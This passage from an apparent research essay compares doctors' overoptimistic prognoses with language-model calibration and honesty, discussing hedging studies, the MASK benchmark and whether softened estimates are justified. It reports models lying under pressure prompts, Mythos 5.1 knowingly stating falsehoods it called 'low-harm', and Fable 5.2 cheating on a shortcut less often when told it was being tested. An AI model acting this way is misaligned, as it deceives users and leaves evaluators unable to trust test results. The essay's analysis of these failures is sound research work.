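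Lamont and Christakis found something similar in doctors. Compared with more confident colleagues, doctors who were less than 50% confident in their prognosis had more than four times the odds of withholding it rather than sharing it frankly. Yet earlier research they cite suggested that doctors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In both cases, confidence seems to have more to do with whether forecasters speak than with whether they are right. A model could accurately report its readiness to answer and still mislead a user who took the figure as the chance of being correct.

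Models also express doubt through hedges such as "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They required a model to use each hedge consistently, but not necessarily as people do. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of its repeated responses that did not contradict that sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence across sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

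The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 between datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The hedges also covered a narrow range of confidence, so "probably" and "possibly" often meant nearly the same thing. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but not much from which hedge it chose.

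### Honesty benchmarks

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known benchmark for comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers neutral questions about the fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies are inconsistent, MASK records no belief. A separate "pressure prompt" then gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, even if the statement is true.

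In the original tests, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that measured only accuracy would have rated these models as better.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a refusal or an evasive answer counts as honest. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. By the same rule, the Chicago doctors would score 60%, although they would have been frank with only 37% of their patients. Reporting frank, withheld and false answers separately would distinguish frankness from evasion.

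More recent results for Claude models are mixed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report a company publishes about a new model), states that Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate on MASK than for other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt called for it. In its reasoning, it recognised that the claims were false but described them as "low-harm". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the open model Llama-3.3-70B answered honestly in 53.6% of cases, and in up to 81.2% when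 researchers adjusted its internal activity while it wrote.

These scores provide little evidence about whether a model reports its probabilities honestly. MASK checks for contradictions between definite claims, so a model that privately gives an answer a 60% probability but reports 95% to the user would usually pass. MASK also deliberately excludes deception by omission. The grant design would cover misreported probabilities, and its "withheld" category would cover some deception by omission.

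A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, tentative by its author's account, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A high honesty score from an obvious test is therefore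 weaker evidence about ordinary conversations than it used to be.

### What doctors' overoptimism implies for benchmarks

Developers sometimes grade a model against experts when they lack outcomes, which can make an accurate prediction look wrong. The Chicago doctors' median prediction was 75 days, but the true median was 26. A prediction of 26 days would look about two-thirds too short compared with the doctors' median, and even further off compared with what they would have told patients. Experts' figures are a useful comparison, but developers need outcomes to judge accuracy.

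A fair comparison also requires the same cases and the same format. The PiPS2 clinicians looked overoptimistic when they chose categories and nearly unbiased when they gave probabilities, so comparing a model's probabilities with doctors' predictions in weeks could make the model look better merely because the formats differ. The audience should match too, so researchers should compare a model's reply to a hopeful user with what a doctor would tell a hopeful patient, and a neutral estimate with a neutral estimate. In Chicago, mixing the two would have changed the result by a factor of 1.2. A human baseline should also include enough people to show how much they differ, but ConfidenceBench has only one volunteer.

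Applying a correction factor from doctors to a model would be a mistake. The factor varies widely even between groups of doctors. In Chicago it was 2.9 for doctors' private estimates and 3.5 for the estimates they communicated. It also applies to lengths of time, so there is no justification for dividing a stated confidence of 90% by 2.9 to get 31%. When models estimated the survival of cancer patients, some of their long-range estimates were already too low, and dividing them would make them worse.

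### Whether models inherit the bias

Language models learn from text people wrote, and companies then train many of them further on people's ratings of the models' answers. Either stage could pass on human biases such as overoptimism and overconfidence, which need separate tests.

The evidence that language models have learned doctors' habit of overestimating survival is thin and inconsistent. Of the two studies described earlier, one found that models' long-range survival estimates were too low, and the other found estimates that were too high. There is also no strong reason to expect models to learn this habit, because doctors mostly give their predictions in private, while medical literature is full of measured survival rates. Rates that predate newer treatments could make a model too pessimistic.

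It is more plausible that models inherit overconfidence from their training text. Xiong and colleagues noticed that the confidence figures models give resemble the way people express confidence. Li and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to how little doubt the training text expresses. People who publish an answer tend to think they know it, so people may write "I'm not sure" less often than they think it. Neither observation tests whether the training text is the cause, because neither compares models trained on text with more and less expressed doubt.

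Raters could add to the problem if they can't tell which of two answers is right and prefer the one that sounds surer. Training on their ratings would then reward higher confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't always worsen calibration, however. Li and colleagues found that a standard version, which did not specifically reward calibration, raised the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 26.5% to 30.9% but lowered that of Mistral-7B from 27.3% to 18.2%. They did not vary what raters preferred, so their comparison can't show whether a preference for confident answers caused the increase in Llama-3-8B.

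A direct test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers, the first with raters who know which answers are right and the second with raters who don't. If only the second copy became more overconfident, the raters' ignorance would be the likely cause. If the model was already as overconfident before this training, the cause would lie in earlier training, either on text or in the first rounds of instruction. Adding the hopeful and unhopeful users from the grant design would show whether the same training also made the model tell people what they wanted to hear.

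### Can a softened estimate be justified?

*Truth in the Most Optimistic Way* (Ubel, 2001), published in the same journal as Lamont and Christakis's study, defended the doctors. Ubel, a physician, had trained under an oncologist who once gave a man six months to live. For seven years, the man phoned every June to say he was still alive and to call the oncologist an idiot. Ubel stopped giving patients specific figures and instead told them, for example, that people with their illness typically live for months, not years.

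Ubel argues that declining to give a number isn't necessarily withholding information. The interviewers had asked doctors to assume that the patient would follow the most typical course and receive the care they expected. A doctor might have an estimate for that typical patient and still doubt that it applied to the person in the room. All the patients had also entered hospice care, so they presumably knew they were dying. Ubel defends the doctors who would have given longer estimates on the grounds that hope itself may help. The editorial cites a study in which AIDS patients who refused to accept what was happening lived nine months longer than those who tried to accept it.

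That study is weak support, because patients who felt better may have found it easier to reject the prognosis, in which case their health explains both the attitude and the longer life. Lamont and Christakis instead stress the harm of false hope. They cite research in which cancer patients who were too optimistic about their prognosis often asked for treatments that most doctors would consider futile. They think doctors should be frank but tactful when patients ask for a prognosis, though they concede that frankness has limited value while doctors' estimates are so inaccurate.

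Ubel's stronger argument supports giving vague prognoses, not false ones. "Months, not years" can be true and leave room for hope without misstating what the doctor believes. A doctor who expects a patient to live 45 days but says 76 misstates that belief, and the family may plan around the longer estimate.

Some of this reasoning extends to language models. A frightened user may not want a percentage, so a model can reasonably describe the range of outcomes first and ask whether the user would like a figure. But Anthropic's description of honesty in the April system card also includes avoiding vague or heavily hedged answers. Describing the range first is compatible with this if the model gives its actual estimate as soon as the user asks.

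The case for knowingly raising the figure is weaker for a model than for a doctor. A doctor may know the patient for months, can see how they take the news, and can correct a false impression at the next visit, while a model often has only what the user has typed to go on and may never hear from them again. A model also answers so many people that a habit of softening would soon become known, and users would discount its good news even when it was accurate. Other software may act on the figure, and raising it then comforts no one. Mythos 5.1's reasoning about "low-harm" falsehoods shows another difficulty, which is that the model that decides to say something false also judges whether it will do harm.
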